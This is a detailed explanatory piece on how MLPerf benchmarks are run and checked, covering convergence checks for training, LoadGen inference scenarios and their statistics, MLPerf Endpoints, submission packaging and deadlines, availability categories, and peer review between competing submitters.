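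After a submission, a program in MLPerf's logging repository called rcp_checker reads the logs and compares the average amount of training with the reference record. It only checks for submissions that need less training than the reference, because needing more already makes a submission's time slower.

In October 2025, psyhtest filed a bug report on the code-sharing site GitHub, *Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, that included the checker's output for a submission that failed. The batch size was 32 sequences of text, and the record held twenty reference runs. Three reached the target after 196,608 sequences, eight after 208,896, five after 221,184 and four after 233,472. The mean was 215,040 and the standard deviation 11,977. The submission's average was 180,576, below the checker's minimum acceptable average of 206,333.

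That minimum matches a one-sided t-test, a standard way to judge whether one average is lower than another by more than chance would explain. The formula is:

minimum = m − t × s × √(1/(n − 2) + 1/(N − 2))

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the reference runs, n is the number of reference runs, and N is the number of runs the submitter must do. Both counts are reduced by two because the highest and lowest results are dropped. The value of t comes from a statistical table and is chosen to give a 5% chance of a false alarm.

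1. With n = 20 and N = 10, the square root is √(1/18 + 1/8) = 0.425.
2. Multiplying by the standard deviation of 11,977 gives about 5,089.
3. The table gives t = 1.711 for groups of 18 and 8, and 1.711 × 5,089 is about 8,707.
4. The minimum is 215,040 − 8,707 = 206,333.

The submission had used 16% less training than the reference mean, and the rule allows about 4%.

A submission that trains exactly like the reference should still fall below the minimum about one time in twenty. The v6.0 round had 95 results from 24 organisations, so at that rate about five would fail by chance even if all of them trained exactly like the reference. The limit is looser for tests with few runs. For Llama 3.1 405B at its largest batch size, with three submitted runs and six reference runs, an average about 8% below the reference would pass under the same formula.

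According to the results page, when a submission passes with less training than the reference, MLCommons normalises its result to the expected number of epochs, so the shorter training does not improve the published time. For example, a submission at batch size 32 that averages 210,000 sequences and takes 60 minutes passes, but its time becomes 60 × 215,040 / 210,000 = 61.4 minutes.

This also removes much of the gain from choosing among runs. On a fixed machine, most of the variation in time comes from how much training each run needs. The fastest of fifty runs will mostly be those that needed the least training, so their average may fail the check. If it passes, normalisation removes any advantage from needing less training than the reference mean. A submitter can still gain by picking runs where the machine was faster, for instance because the network was quiet. A submitter whose runs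 normally need more training than the reference can also gain, since its lucky runs still fall within the reference's normal range.

### Between the recorded batch sizes

Submitters choose their own batch sizes, many of which have no reference record. For those sizes, the checker estimates the expected amount of training by linear interpolation between the nearest recorded sizes on either side. For Llama 3.1 8B, the v5.1 records cover batch sizes of 16, 64 and 128 sequences, with mean training lengths of 161,587, 226,714 and 345,907 sequences. A batch size of 32 is a third of the way from 16 to 64, so the estimate is 161,587 + (226,714 − 161,587) / 3, or about 183,300 sequences.

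Before using the records, the checker removes any that lie above the line between their neighbours, because a high point probably comes from badly chosen reference settings. This step once had a bug: after removing a point, the code didn't retest the point to its left, so some bad records stayed in. Submissions with batch sizes near a bad record could fail unfairly or have their times wrongly scaled up.

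The record of 215,040 in psyhtest's report looks like one of these bad points. It is 17% above the 183,300 estimated from the later records for the same batch size. The failed submission, at 180,576, was 1.5% below that estimate. If the spread is estimated along the same straight line, the minimum would be about 178,500 and the submission would have passed.

In that case the reference was slow and the submitter had probably done nothing wrong. Submitters may tune the learning rate and warm-up in this test, though AMD notes that the results must still fit the RCPs. A submitter can find better settings than the task force did while following the rules, and the checker cannot distinguish this from cheating.

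psyhtest listed two ways out. Nvidia could supply new reference points within days, or the submitter could lengthen the warm-up and adjust the learning rate so that the model learned more slowly. The second means wasting computing time on purpose to satisfy a check. It would at least treat everyone alike if the reference were equally slow at every batch size, but here only the record at 32 seems to have been off. A company whose machine ran best at 32 would have had to match a standard 17% slower than the one implied for its rivals at 16 and 64, and its published time would have been longer for a reason that had nothing to do with its hardware.

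## Measuring inference speed under a fixed load

The speed of inference, or running a trained model, depends on how the work arrives. A chip may process photographs far faster when a million of them are waiting in memory than when users send them one at a time. The organisers therefore have to control the load, meaning which queries arrive and when, as strictly as they control the model. Because inference leaves the weights fixed, they don't have to average over a random learning process or check a reference convergence point.

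### One load generator for everyone

MLPerf controls the load by writing the program that produces it, LoadGen (load generator). The submitter supplies only the system that answers the queries, including the chips, memory, operating system and the code that runs the model. The rules that MLPerf (2019) drafted for v0.5, the first inference round, made LoadGen compulsory. LoadGen sends the queries, records the latency of each one (the time between sending the query and receiving the reply), checks the accuracy of the answers and computes the score.

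If submitters wrote their own load generators, each would make many small choices that affect the result. One might space its queries evenly, so that no two arrived together. Another might start timing only after copying an image into the chip's own memory. Both submitters could defend their choices, but a buyer comparing the two results could not tell how much of the difference came from the generators.

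MLPerf requires submitters to run LoadGen on the processor that real queries would reach first, usually the one connected to the network or the camera. Queries must wait in main memory, so that the measured time includes moving them to the accelerator, as real queries would require. Submitters may do a short list of preparations without being timed, such as resizing an image or converting its number format. Any other preparation counts towards the measured time.

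When the system signals that it is ready, LoadGen starts the clock and sends queries until it has reached both a minimum number of queries and a minimum duration. It then waits for the outstanding answers and reports an error if any do not arrive, so a system can't improve its latency by dropping slow queries.

### Four patterns of arrival

A query contains one or more samples, such as images or sentences. MLPerf has four main patterns for sending queries, which it calls scenarios, and each has its own score.

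| Scenario | How queries arrive | Score | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single stream | One sample; the next follows when the answer is back | 90th-percentile latency | A phone app |
| Multistream | Eight samples together; the next eight follow when the answers are back | 99th-percentile latency | A car with several cameras |
| Server | One sample at a time, at random moments | Highest arrival rate the system can sustain within a latency limit | A website |
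| Offline | All samples at once | Samples per second | Sorting a photo archive overnight |

The 90th-percentile latency is the time within which the system answers 90% of queries. An average would be less useful to someone building an app, because a system could have a good average and still be slow for one in ten users.

Multistream worked differently in v0.5. LoadGen sent a query at fixed intervals, every 50 milliseconds for ResNet-50, and dropped the new query if the system was still working on the last one. The score was the largest number of samples per query that the system could keep up with. According to MLCommons, rounds from v2.0 onwards use the version in the table. Old multistream scores are therefore counts, where higher is better, while new ones are times, where lower is better, and one can't be converted into the other.

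The server scenario is the hardest to game and probably the closest to what a web company needs. LoadGen draws the arrival times from a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. At an average of 1,000 queries per second, ten queries typically arrive in 10 milliseconds, but eighteen or more arrive in about one in seventy such intervals. The system has to handle these bursts and still answer nearly every query in time.

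In the 2019 draft, the latency limits ranged from 10 milliseconds for MobileNet, a small image classifier, to 250 milliseconds for translation. The limit for ResNet-50 was 15 milliseconds. For image models, 99% of queries had to meet the limit, compared with 97% for translation. LoadGen searched for the highest passing rate by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. It then tested that rate five times and lowered it if any run failed.

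The latency limit usually makes a system slower in the server scenario than offline, because chips are most efficient with large batches. Suppose a chip needs 10 milliseconds to process 32 images and 4 milliseconds to process 8. Offline, it can process 3,200 images per second in batches of 32. In the server scenario, an image that arrives just after a batch of 32 has started waits 10 milliseconds for that batch and another 10 for its own, which exceeds ResNet-50's 15-millisecond limit. With batches of 8, the longest such wait is 8 milliseconds, but the chip can process only 2,000 images per second. A buyer who runs a website and looks only at the offline score would overestimate the chip's throughput by 60%.

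Users read a language model's answer while the model is still writing it, so these tests need two latency limits, one on the time to the first token and one on the time per token after that. Some tests also have an interactive scenario with tighter limits for services such as coding assistants. According to NVIDIA, the interactive scenario for DeepSeek-R1 in v6.0 requires a minimum token rate five times as high as in the server scenario and a time to first token 1.3 times shorter. MLCommons allows speculative decoding on this test to make such limits reachable.

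Few tests use every scenario. In v6.0, GPT-OSS 120B has offline, server and interactive versions, while Qwen3-VL, which reads images and text, has only offline and server. The video generator WAN 2.2 has a single-stream test, since someone who asks for a video normally waits for that one video.

### The accuracy gate and the random seeds

LoadGen also runs in a second mode that measures accuracy, because submitters could gain speed by rounding the weights too far. The speed counts only if the system passes this accuracy test. In v0.5, a system needed at least 99% of the accuracy that the reference model reaches with 32-bit numbers. Some later tests require 99.9%.

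The 32-bit ResNet-50 reference labels 76.46% of images correctly, or 38,230 of the 50,000 validation images. A system that must meet the 99% gate, meaning 99% of the reference's accuracy, can get 382 fewer right. Under a 99.9% gate it could get only 38 fewer right, which would rule out much of the aggressive rounding. Because the gate is relative, a weak model can still pass if its accuracy stays close enough to that of its own reference.

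The marking method depends on the task. For DeepSeek-R1, MLCommons uses exact matches on mathematics and general questions, and runs the model's code for programming problems.

The accuracy run uses each sample in the test library exactly once. The speed run draws samples at random and can pick the same one twice, so a system that stored its answers could return some of them without running the model again. MLPerf bans such caching, and a separate test checks for it. Submitters in v0.5 also had to use the same code for both runs. Otherwise a submitter could pass the accuracy test with one version of its program and then time a faster, less accurate version.

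MLPerf fixes the random number generator in advance but announces its seed only a week before the submission deadline. Every submitter gets the same sequence of random queries, so none gets an easier one, and they have little time to tune their systems to it. The 2019 rules also forbid submitters from using their knowledge of LoadGen's code to predict quiet spells and bursts in the server scenario, which they could do once they had the seed.

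### How many queries a run needed

A latency percentile measured on a few hundred queries is unreliable because a handful of slow answers can shift it. MLPerf calculated the required number of queries the way a pollster chooses a sample size, since each query either meets the latency limit or misses it.

Let p be the share of queries that should meet the limit, and n the number of queries in the run. If the true share is p, the share seen in a run varies around it with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). To be confident that the run's figure lies within a margin m of the truth, the organisers need z standard deviations to equal m, where z depends on the level of confidence:

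z × √(p(1 − p)/n) = m

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / m²

MLPerf chose 99% confidence, for which z is about 2.576, and admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. It set the margin at one twentieth of the distance between p and 100%. For the 90th percentile, the margin is 0.10 / 20 = 0.005, and the sum goes as follows:

1. p(1 − p) is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
2. Dividing by m², which is 0.000025, gives 3,600.
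3. Multiplying by z², about 6.635, gives 23,886.

MLPerf rounded this up to 24,576, which is 3 × 2¹³. For the 99th percentile, the margin shrinks to 0.0005 and n grows to 262,742, which MLPerf rounded up to 270,336. This is eleven times as many queries because slow queries are ten times rarer and the margin is ten times narrower.

The margin leaves room for selective reporting, as in training. MLPerf noted that about one run in a hundred would make a system look marginally better than it is. The only remedy in the rules at that point was an appeal to conscience, in which the drafters called picking the best runs "very naughty".

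### Early stopping and the ten-minute minimum

A fixed count of 270,336 queries suits a fast image classifier, which can finish in minutes. A small machine running a large language model at five answers per second would need 15 hours for one run, and finding the best server rate takes many runs.

MLCommons later replaced the fixed count with a test called early stopping, which lets a run finish once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose 99% of queries must meet the limit. LoadGen counts the late answers and calculates how likely it would be to see so few if exactly 1% of all queries were late. If that probability is at most 1%, the system passes. The number of late answers it can get away with depends on the length of the run:

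| Queries in the run | Late answers allowed | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 662 | 1 | 0.15% |
| 3,000 | about 17 | 0.57% |
| 270,336 | about 2,580 | 0.95% |

The slow machine in the example can therefore stop after ten minutes and 3,000 queries, provided no more than about 17 answers were late. A run this short requires a larger margin, so a system that is late on 0.9% of queries would usually fail with about 27 late answers, even though it meets the requirement. Its owner can run it for longer or lower the arrival rate. The single-stream and multistream scenarios have no limit to pass, so LoadGen uses the same statistics to report a latency slightly above the one it measured. The difference shrinks as the run gets longer.

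Runs must also last at least ten minutes, up from 60 seconds in v0.5. The minimum matters most for fast systems, which can collect enough queries within seconds. A chip may run at a high clock speed for a minute and then slow down as it heats up, so a short run could overstate the speed a customer would get in sustained use.

LoadGen prints the results of these checks after each run. AMD's published summary of a Llama 2 70B server run in v6.0 has separate lines for minimum duration, minimum queries and early stopping, and lists early stopping results separately for time to first token and time per token. The run produced about 100,000 tokens per second and counted as valid.

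### Testing a system through its web address

The original LoadGen runs in the same process as the model's software, and a customer who rents a model cannot run it this way. MLPerf Endpoints, which MLCommons first demonstrated in March 2026, therefore puts the test program in a separate client that sends requests over the network. MLCommons needs only a web address from the submitter.

The client must not become the slowest part of the test. In a result that CoreWeave published from the v0.7 round in July, 68 Nvidia GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 handled 16,384 simultaneous requests and produced 441,740 tokens per second, all of which the client had to receive and time. MLCommons spreads this work over many processes and opens the network connections before the run starts.

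Endpoints has also changed the load. The client now keeps a fixed number of requests in progress, known as the concurrency, instead of sending them at random times. According to SemiAnalysis' *Concurrency*, an entry in a guide to its inference benchmark, more simultaneous requests give the chips larger batches, which raises total output, but each request gets a smaller share of the machine and its text appears more slowly. Beyond some point, total output stops rising, as MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* site explains.

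A fixed concurrency is easier on a system that falls behind than the old server scenario, because the client holds back new requests until old ones finish. With the server scenario's Poisson arrivals, requests keep coming and the queue grows. The number of users on a real service rises and falls, so a buyer who expects sudden surges has to allow for loads above the concurrency in the chart.

One number could not describe such a system, so submitters have to measure it at several loads. MLCommons's checking program for Endpoints requires 7 to 32 measured points for each model on each system. The submitter declares the highest concurrency the system supports, which must be more than 32, and the program divides the range below it into four regions: low latency, low throughput, medium throughput and high throughput. Each region must contain at least one point. Otherwise, a submitter could measure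 only at loads that suited its hardware.

Every point must run for a minimum time, which depends on its region, and complete a minimum number of requests, which depends on the data set. The program checks that completed and failed requests add up to the number sent. The system has to send text to the client as it generates it, because the time to first token is meaningless if each answer arrives in one piece.

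### The accuracy gate in Endpoints

Commercial providers often trade some accuracy for speed. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) found that 24 of 103 commercial endpoints scored statistically below the company's own copy of the same model. In Endpoints, a submission must meet the quality target for its model. According to MLCommons, the client includes three standard accuracy tests: GPQA (hard science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

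A submission holds one set of accuracy files for the whole curve, but submitters may tune the batch and parallelism settings separately for each point. A good accuracy score at one setting is therefore only indirect evidence of accuracy at the others.

Version 1.0 partly closes this gap. Its tests imitate AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and call other programs. The benchmark compares the agent's program calls with reference values during the speed runs (NVIDIA, 2026). A separate test, SWE-bench Verified, checks whether the model can still fix real software bugs from start to finish.

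Agents also make the load heavier over time, because each step adds to the history the model has to read. In the v1.0 data, the median history grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. Nvidia's entries reuse the computation already done on the earlier part of a conversation, a technique called prefix caching. Commercial services do the same. This differs from the caching that MLPerf banned in 2019, because the system still has to generate every answer.

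### Steps instead of a smooth curve

The main Endpoints chart plots a system's total throughput against interactivity, the number of tokens per second each user receives. MLCommons connects the measured points with steps instead of the smooth line used in most charts of this kind, so the chart never shows a speed that nobody measured.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 tokens per second in total when each user gets 50, and 30,000 when each user gets 20. A straight line between the two points would give 20,000 tokens per second for a buyer who needs 35 per user. But performance can fall abruptly between two loads, for example when the memory fills up. If the true figure were 16,000, the line would overstate it by 25%. David Kanter said in an interview for Nutanix's *New Gold Standard Metrics for AI Performance Click into APIs* (2026) that MLCommons wants to avoid distortions of 20% to 30%.

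With steps, the same buyer reads off 10,000, the throughput at the nearest measured point that gives each user at least 35 tokens per second. This figure is too low, but the system has reached it in a measurement. Steps also give submitters a reason to measure more than the minimum of seven points, because an extra point can raise the chart but never lower it. Submitters can add points later, since Endpoints takes entries all year.

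### Two systems at the same speed per user

Nvidia's v1.0 comparison of its GB300 and Vera Rubin systems used the language model Kimi K3 on both. Each figure comes from a load at which users still received at least 50 tokens per second on average.

| | GB300 (verified) | Vera Rubin (provisional) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
| Simultaneous requests | 48 | 1,024 |
| Total tokens per second | 2,210 | 41,414 |
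| Tokens per second per user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Time to first token, 90th percentile | 2.3 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Power | 60 kW | 100.9 kW |
| Tokens per second per kW | 36.8 | 410 |

Koparkar described these results on 16 November as released that day, but that date fits only the training results in the same post.

The last row gives a ratio of about 11 in favour of Vera Rubin. Much of the advantage comes from the load, because the new system can serve 21 times as many requests before each user's speed drops to 50 tokens per second. But at that load, users wait twice as long for an answer to begin. The 50-token minimum does not account for that wait, so a company whose users care mainly about a quick first response would need a different comparison.

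The comparison at the floor of 50 also depends on which points were measured. Vera Rubin has a point just above 50, while the nearest usable GB300 point is at 56.2. A GB300 measurement slightly closer to 50 would probably have shown higher throughput. This probably explains at most a small part of the elevenfold gap, but it could change which of two similar systems ranks first.

The definitions of speed and power also affect the result. Nvidia labels the per-user speeds end-to-end averages. Dividing total throughput by the number of requests gives lower speeds, 46 for the GB300 and 40 for Vera Rubin, both below the floor. The power figures are provisioned power, the amount a data centre sets aside for the machine. MLCommons accepts power figures on its *MLPerf Inference* results page only if the submitter measured the whole system at the wall during the test.

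## Packaging and submitting results

The logs from timed runs mean little without the code and machine that produced them, so MLPerf requires submitters to provide a package of material that a competitor can use to check the result. Preparation starts about two months before the deadline.

MLPerf's May 2024 submission rules require submitters to register at least eight weeks ahead and start attending the submitters' working group. Submitters must also name two contacts with GitHub accounts, because the review takes place on GitHub, and sign MLCommons' contributor licence agreement. The agreement puts the submitted code on terms compatible with Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone reuse and change the code. Libraries from other companies can keep their own licences.

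A company's tuned code is published with its result. MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines*, a checklist from 2024, points newcomers to this code because the reference implementations are too slow to submit. A software advantage may therefore last only about one round, unless it is in a library that the vendor releases only in compiled form.

### What goes into the package

| Item | What a reviewer can check with it |
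|---|---|
| System description | Which chips, memory, network and software versions produced the result, and whether customers can get them |
| Code | Whether the model and method match the reference implementation |
| Notes on each combination of system and code | For inference, which weights the submitter started from, in what number format, and whether it changed or retrained them |
| Scripts for set-up, data and timed runs | Whether somebody else could repeat the run |
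| Logs of every run handed in | Whether the runs were valid, and whether the score follows from them |

The system description has about thirty fields. The number of chips, their memory, the network and the type of cooling are required, but the chips' clock frequency is optional. In the rules' sample entry, the remark "I overclocked it!" appears in an optional notes field. A reviewer may therefore have to ask whether a chip ran faster than its standard speed.

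For training, the code must show the data order, starting weights, optimiser, hyperparameters and method of checking quality. Open-division submitters must disclose the same things, although theirs need not match the reference. Closed inference entries may include pseudo-code or a written description of the model instead of source code. This makes it easier to take part without revealing everything, but a reviewer who reads only a description has to trust that the program follows it.

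Training submitters must also include any script that changed the logs after a run. Inference accuracy logs can be very large, so submitters shorten them with an official tool and keep the originals, which MLPerf may request during the review.

### What the checkers catch

MLCommons' *Submission Generation*, part of its inference documentation, describes software that assembles the package. The software fills in the system details, arranges the folders, shortens the accuracy logs and runs the submission checker, a program that looks for missing files and invalid results. An optional step filters out invalid results before the check. This saves submitters trouble, but reviewers may never see those results.

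Under the 2024 rules, submitters encrypt the package and upload it to MLCommons' cloud storage, which opens fourteen days before the deadline. The submitter then enters its private key on a web page, which decrypts the package, checks it and displays the scores or errors. If the scores are right, the submitter confirms them and receives a receipt by email. MLPerf disregards unconfirmed packages.

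For inference, MLCommons' *Submission Infrastructure* guide, as of November 2025, describes a shorter procedure without separate encryption or confirmation steps. The submitter logs in with an identifier, uploads the package, and receives the checker's report by email with a spreadsheet of the results. Submitters can upload as often as they like, but by default only the last package that passes the checker counts. A company can therefore submit a safe version early and replace it as its tuning improves, but a trial package uploaded in the final hour would also replace a better one if it passed.

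A result that passes the checker still has to go through review. Under MLCommons' checklist, reviewers must read the system description themselves, because the checker tests only whether a field exists, not whether the answer makes sense. They must also check by hand the contents of the power-measurement files, the instructions for repeating the run, and whether a data-centre system has the required error-correcting memory.

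Replacing a missing log can take a long time. A closed data-centre entry needs a run of at least ten minutes in each of two scenarios. Most tests also need two compliance runs per scenario, which check for particular kinds of rule-breaking and last at least ten minutes each. Together these runs take at least an hour for one model, not counting the accuracy run or the search for the best server rate.

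### Why everyone submits at once

All submitters have the same deadline, normally 1 p.m. Pacific time on a Friday, and none sees a rival's results before then. Half an hour later, the chair of the working group sends everyone a summary of all the results.

Suppose one company trains a model in 20.0 minutes and its rival takes 20.3. If the rival saw the faster time a week early, it could spend the week looking for a 1.5% gain. It might not need to improve its system, because language-model training times vary by roughly 5% from noise alone and it could repeat its runs until a set averaged less than 20 minutes. The last company to submit would always have the advantage, so every company would wait. Hiding the results lets companies upload early without helping their rivals, and MLPerf encourages them to do so.

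Submitters can still react to rivals' results after the common deadline. The rules deliberately let training submitters borrow a competitor's hyperparameters. Any submitter may also withdraw some or all of its results until the Wednesday of week 3, 19 days after seeing everyone else's. A company that is last on one test can remove that result and publish the rest. The public cannot inspect results or code during the review, and MLCommons later deletes the private repository that held them, so a vendor missing from a table may still have run the test.

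### Late submissions

MLPerf accepts packages for up to 60 minutes after the deadline without asking for a reason. Under the rules, this grace period "will be advertised as little as possible" and the limit is strict. In an emergency such as a hurricane or a terrorist attack, the chair can wait up to 72 hours. While waiting, the chair withholds all results so the delayed submitter cannot see its rivals' numbers. The review committee must approve the emergency at its first meeting, or MLPerf disregards the submission.

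The calendar schedules the summary for 1:30 p.m., but the one-hour grace period runs until 2 p.m. A submitter with two finished packages could therefore choose between them after seeing the summary, though half an hour is too short to retune a large system. The chair can avoid this by holding the summary until 2 p.m.

The deadline caused a dispute in August 2022, during the Inference v2.1 round. Some submissions came late, and how to handle them went to a vote in the review meetings. MLCommons' *Late submissions restricted to only extraordinary circumstances*, a GitHub discussion, records the argument that followed.

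Arjun Suresh wanted to add a second grace period for packaging, because first-time submitters might not foresee that it could take them up to about an hour. He also wanted to avoid another vote in later rounds. Dilip Sequeira of Nvidia objected that packaging delays were like any other engineering delay, and that if MLPerf allowed extra time for packaging, submitters would keep optimising until the deadline and package afterwards. Sequeira added that a late submission in an earlier round had led to an extremely contentious review and to the current rules, and that all of the submitters who were late in August had been working-group members at that time.

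Sequeira's argument about incentives seems right, since submitters would soon plan around an extra hour they knew about. But Suresh had a point about awareness, because a grace period that MLPerf avoids advertising mostly helps companies that already know the rulebook well. Suresh had looked for the rule in the inference group's policies, but it was in MLCommons' general ones. Suresh also doubted that submitters would vote to enforce a rule they had never heard of, and believed that no one in the round had used the grace period. A participant noted that the last upload through the web page came at 12:52:56, eleven seconds after the one before it.

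The participants then worked out a narrower exception. If a fault in the checker blocked an upload, the submitter would send out a hash of its package, a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if the contents change. Once MLCommons had repaired the checker, other submitters could confirm that the package was the same one. The submitter would have to show that the checker was at fault and could change only what the repair required. The May 2024 rules contain the strict 60-minute limit but not the hash procedure.

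### From the deadline to publication

The rules give this example of a calendar, in which week 0 is the week of the deadline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Week −2, Wednesday | Last day to sign the licence agreement and name contacts |
| Week −2, Friday | Chair opens the private repository; submitters test their access |
| Week −1, Friday | Inference submitters hand in their account of how they rounded the weights, and receive the random seeds |
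| Week 0, Thursday | Last day to tell the chair that no submission is coming |
| Week 0, Friday | 1 p.m.: deadline. 1:30 p.m.: summary of all results |
| Week 1 | Submitters file objections to one another's work, by Friday |
| Week 2 | Submitters answer; the review committee decides |
| Week 3, Monday | Training submitters declare which settings they will borrow |
| Week 3, Tuesday | Committee settles the scores |
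| Week 3, Wednesday | Final code and results due; last chance to withdraw |
| Week 4, Monday | Submitters may brief journalists under embargo |
| Week 4, Wednesday | 10 a.m.: results become public |

The calendar leaves 26 days between submission and publication. Both 2022 rounds listed in the rules followed this schedule. Inference v2.1 ran from 5 to 31 August, and Training v2.1 ran from 14 October to 9 November.

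### Systems that customers cannot buy yet

Chip makers want to show results for products they have not yet released. MLPerf accepts these, but puts each result in one of three categories.

| Category | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Customers can buy or rent it by the submission date | Public, or released to customers, including official beta versions |
| Preview | Must reach customers in time for a later round | Parts that new hardware needs may still be private |
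| Research, development or internal (RDI) | Does not qualify for the other two | May be private |

To count as available, a system must have a price, at least one outside customer and public evidence that it is on sale. Other customers must be able to get it within a reasonable time, which means on demand for the smallest systems and within a few months for the largest. The first customers may have come through an early-access programme, but the company must have opened sales to others by the submission date.

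An available system must use software that customers can obtain. The submitter can include the software in the package, point to an exact version in a public repository, or name a released program. MLCommons' checklist bars nightly builds, which are automatic daily versions of a program that its developers have not officially released. The ban is narrow, because the rules accept any version of open-source code in an official repository, so a submitter could apparently compile the same day's code itself.

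Preview and RDI entries may depend on private software, but the submitter must still identify it exactly. The submitter gives the identifier from its internal system for private source code, and a checksum for a finished program. Reviewers cannot read the program, but they can use the checksum to confirm later that the company has supplied the same file. For a preview entry, the company is expected to release the software in the next round at least 140 days after the submission.

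A company that submits a preview system must submit it again as an available system by a specified later round. The available version must perform at least as well, allowing for noise, or MLCommons marks the preview result invalid. If the company resubmits a training system with fewer chips, it must use fewer chip-minutes than the preview. If the new system has more chips, it only has to finish faster. For example, if the preview used 64 chips for 20 minutes, or 1,280 chip-minutes, a 32-chip system would have to finish in under 40 minutes. A 128-chip system that took 19 minutes would pass this test, even though it used 2,432 chip-minutes. To limit such cases, the rules also require results that cover at least the smallest and largest system sizes in the preview.

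If every test in a preview submission has left the suite by the time the company must rerun them, it reruns one of the retired tests for the working group, and the result does not appear in the public table. A chip that was on sale before the previous round cannot enter as a preview, even if it has never appeared in MLPerf.

The RDI category requires no such follow-up test, so a company could be tempted to enter a nearly finished product there. The rules discourage this by keeping RDI components out of the available category until the submission cycle after next, or for 221 days if that is longer. A company that wants to advertise an available result soon after launch is better off choosing preview and accepting the later test.

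The weakness of the preview rule is that a result can influence buyers for about half a year before MLCommons declares it invalid, and the invalidation will probably get less attention than the launch did.

### Endpoints without a deadline

In 2026 Endpoints replaced the common deadline with submission at any time, an approach MLCommons took from SPEC and TPC. Submitters can start with a basic set of measurements and add points as their software improves. The aim is for vendors to include MLPerf results in product launches and for buyers to ask for them when requesting bids, without waiting for the next round.

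A vendor that just missed Inference v6.0 this year had to wait at least five and a half months to publish in v6.1, and software updates can make a machine much faster in that time. According to Nutanix, Steve McDowell of NAND Research found that Nvidia's GB300 systems had 2.77 times the throughput per GPU on one reasoning test that they had six months earlier, almost entirely because of software. If the gain was steady, it was about 18% a month, and a three-month-old score would have understated the machine's speed by 40%.

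The same arithmetic creates a problem for a rolling table. The results in a fixed round are all from about the same date, but a rolling table may list a system measured in July beside one measured in October, and three months of software work could make identical hardware 1.66 times as fast. Readers therefore have to compare the dates as well as the speeds. Small companies may suffer most, since they may publish once and fall behind vendors whose large engineering teams can update their results often.

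The procedure is simpler than in a fixed round. According to MLCommons' instructions for its submission tools as of June 2026, the submitter registers each run, selects which ones to submit and declares the availability category. The software then assembles and checks the package, uploads it and opens a pull request, a proposed change to a shared repository that others can examine. The submitter can later add or remove a run, or withdraw the whole submission.

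Registering each run gives MLCommons a record of the runs behind a submission. This record could make selective reporting easier to detect, but submitters can delete a run and its archive, and the procedure doesn't force them to register runs they want to hide.

The automatic checker runs more calculations than the older checklist describes. It recalculates total throughput and divides it by the number of simultaneous requests to test the stated speed per user. In CoreWeave's v0.7 results, for example, 441,740 tokens per second over 16,384 requests is about 27 per user, so a file that listed 40 would be inconsistent. The checker also confirms that all points use the same data set and that any accuracy result marked as a pass meets its target. These tests catch mistakes and crude manipulation, but a consistent set of false numbers would pass.

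None of this hides a rival's results, so a company can look at a competitor's published curve, tune its system at one point on that curve and publish a slightly better figure. Endpoints limits the damage by letting the competitor add a better point as soon as it has one. In a fixed round, a company that submitted last could keep its advantage until the next round. MLCommons also kept peer review and audits, so a figure chosen to beat a rival must still come from a valid run. Tuning to win is legitimate as long as customers can get the same settings.

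Rolling submission also removes the point, a week before the deadline, when inference submitters receive a secret random seed. This matters less than it would have under the old server scenario, because Endpoints has no random arrival times to predict.

Endpoints still has traces of the old rounds. CoreWeave dates its v0.7 results to 28 July and compares them with others "in the round". The larger change is that buyers can now see a provisional result while competitors are still looking for errors. Under the 2024 rules for fixed rounds, competitors had a week to file objections, and the review committee settled the scores, before the public saw any results. In March, MLCommons planned for submitters to publish Endpoints results that had already passed review, but the Vera Rubin figures that NVIDIA quoted in November were still provisional.

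## Peer review by competing submitters

Most of the people who check an MLPerf entry work for competing companies. Once the chair has sent out the results, every submitter in the round can read everyone else's package. A submitter that thinks a rival's entry breaks a rule can file a formal complaint, called an objection. If the two companies can't settle it, a review committee made up largely of submitters decides.

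### Who reviews whom

Under MLPerf's 2024 rules, each submitter has a representative on the committee. The other members are the chairs of the benchmark's working group, the chairs of the power measurement group, and MLCommons' executive director and board president. The working group may appoint a review chair to run the meetings. Each organisation has one vote, even if several of its employees sit on the committee, and parent companies and subsidiaries share that vote.

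*Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026) lists the 24 submitters in April's round. They included Nvidia, Google, Intel and the Stevens Institute of Technology, a university entering for the first time. Oana Balmau and Scott Wasson led the review.

After the automatic checks, submitters read one another's code and results to see whether they follow the rules and make sense. *MLPerf HPC* (Farrell, Emani and colleagues, 2021) describes this order for MLPerf's supercomputer suite, which closely follows MLPerf Training's procedures.

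MLPerf requires each submitter to review at least one other entry. It ranks submitters by their number of results and pairs them off from the top. If seven companies enter with 60, 45, 20, 12, 5, 3 and 1 results, the companies with 60 and 45 review each other, as do those with 20 and 12. The last three form a group because the number of submitters is odd. This keeps the workloads roughly even, so a submitter with one result doesn't have to review sixty.

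The ranking does not account for which submitters compete with each other. Cloud companies and server makers often enter systems built on another member's chips, as CoreWeave does with Nvidia's, so two companies that run the same vendor's code could be paired. Neither would gain much by reporting a fault that its own entry shares.

The pairing is only a minimum. Kanter wrote in 2021 slides that all submitters review all submissions, and AMD's engineers are free to read everything Nvidia submits. Time limits how much they can read, because objections are due a week after submission. In a round with 24 submitters, a company that wanted to read everything would have to review 23 packages in five working days while answering questions about its own. A large chip maker can divide that work among a team, but a university group or a small start-up probably can't.

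### One objection from filing to settlement

Suppose company B enters the GPT-OSS 20B training test with code that sets ε, a small constant in the Adam optimiser, to 10⁻⁸. The reference code uses 10⁻⁵, and ε is not on the list of settings that submitters may change. An engineer at company A notices this and opens an issue (a discussion thread) in the private GitHub repository.

In the issue, A must cite the offending lines of B's code and the section of the rules that they violate. If A claims that the code does not match the reference, A must also cite the corresponding reference lines. A therefore can't make a vague accusation, such as that B's time looks too good. The requirement is harder to meet for closed inference entries, where B may have supplied a written description of the model instead of source code.

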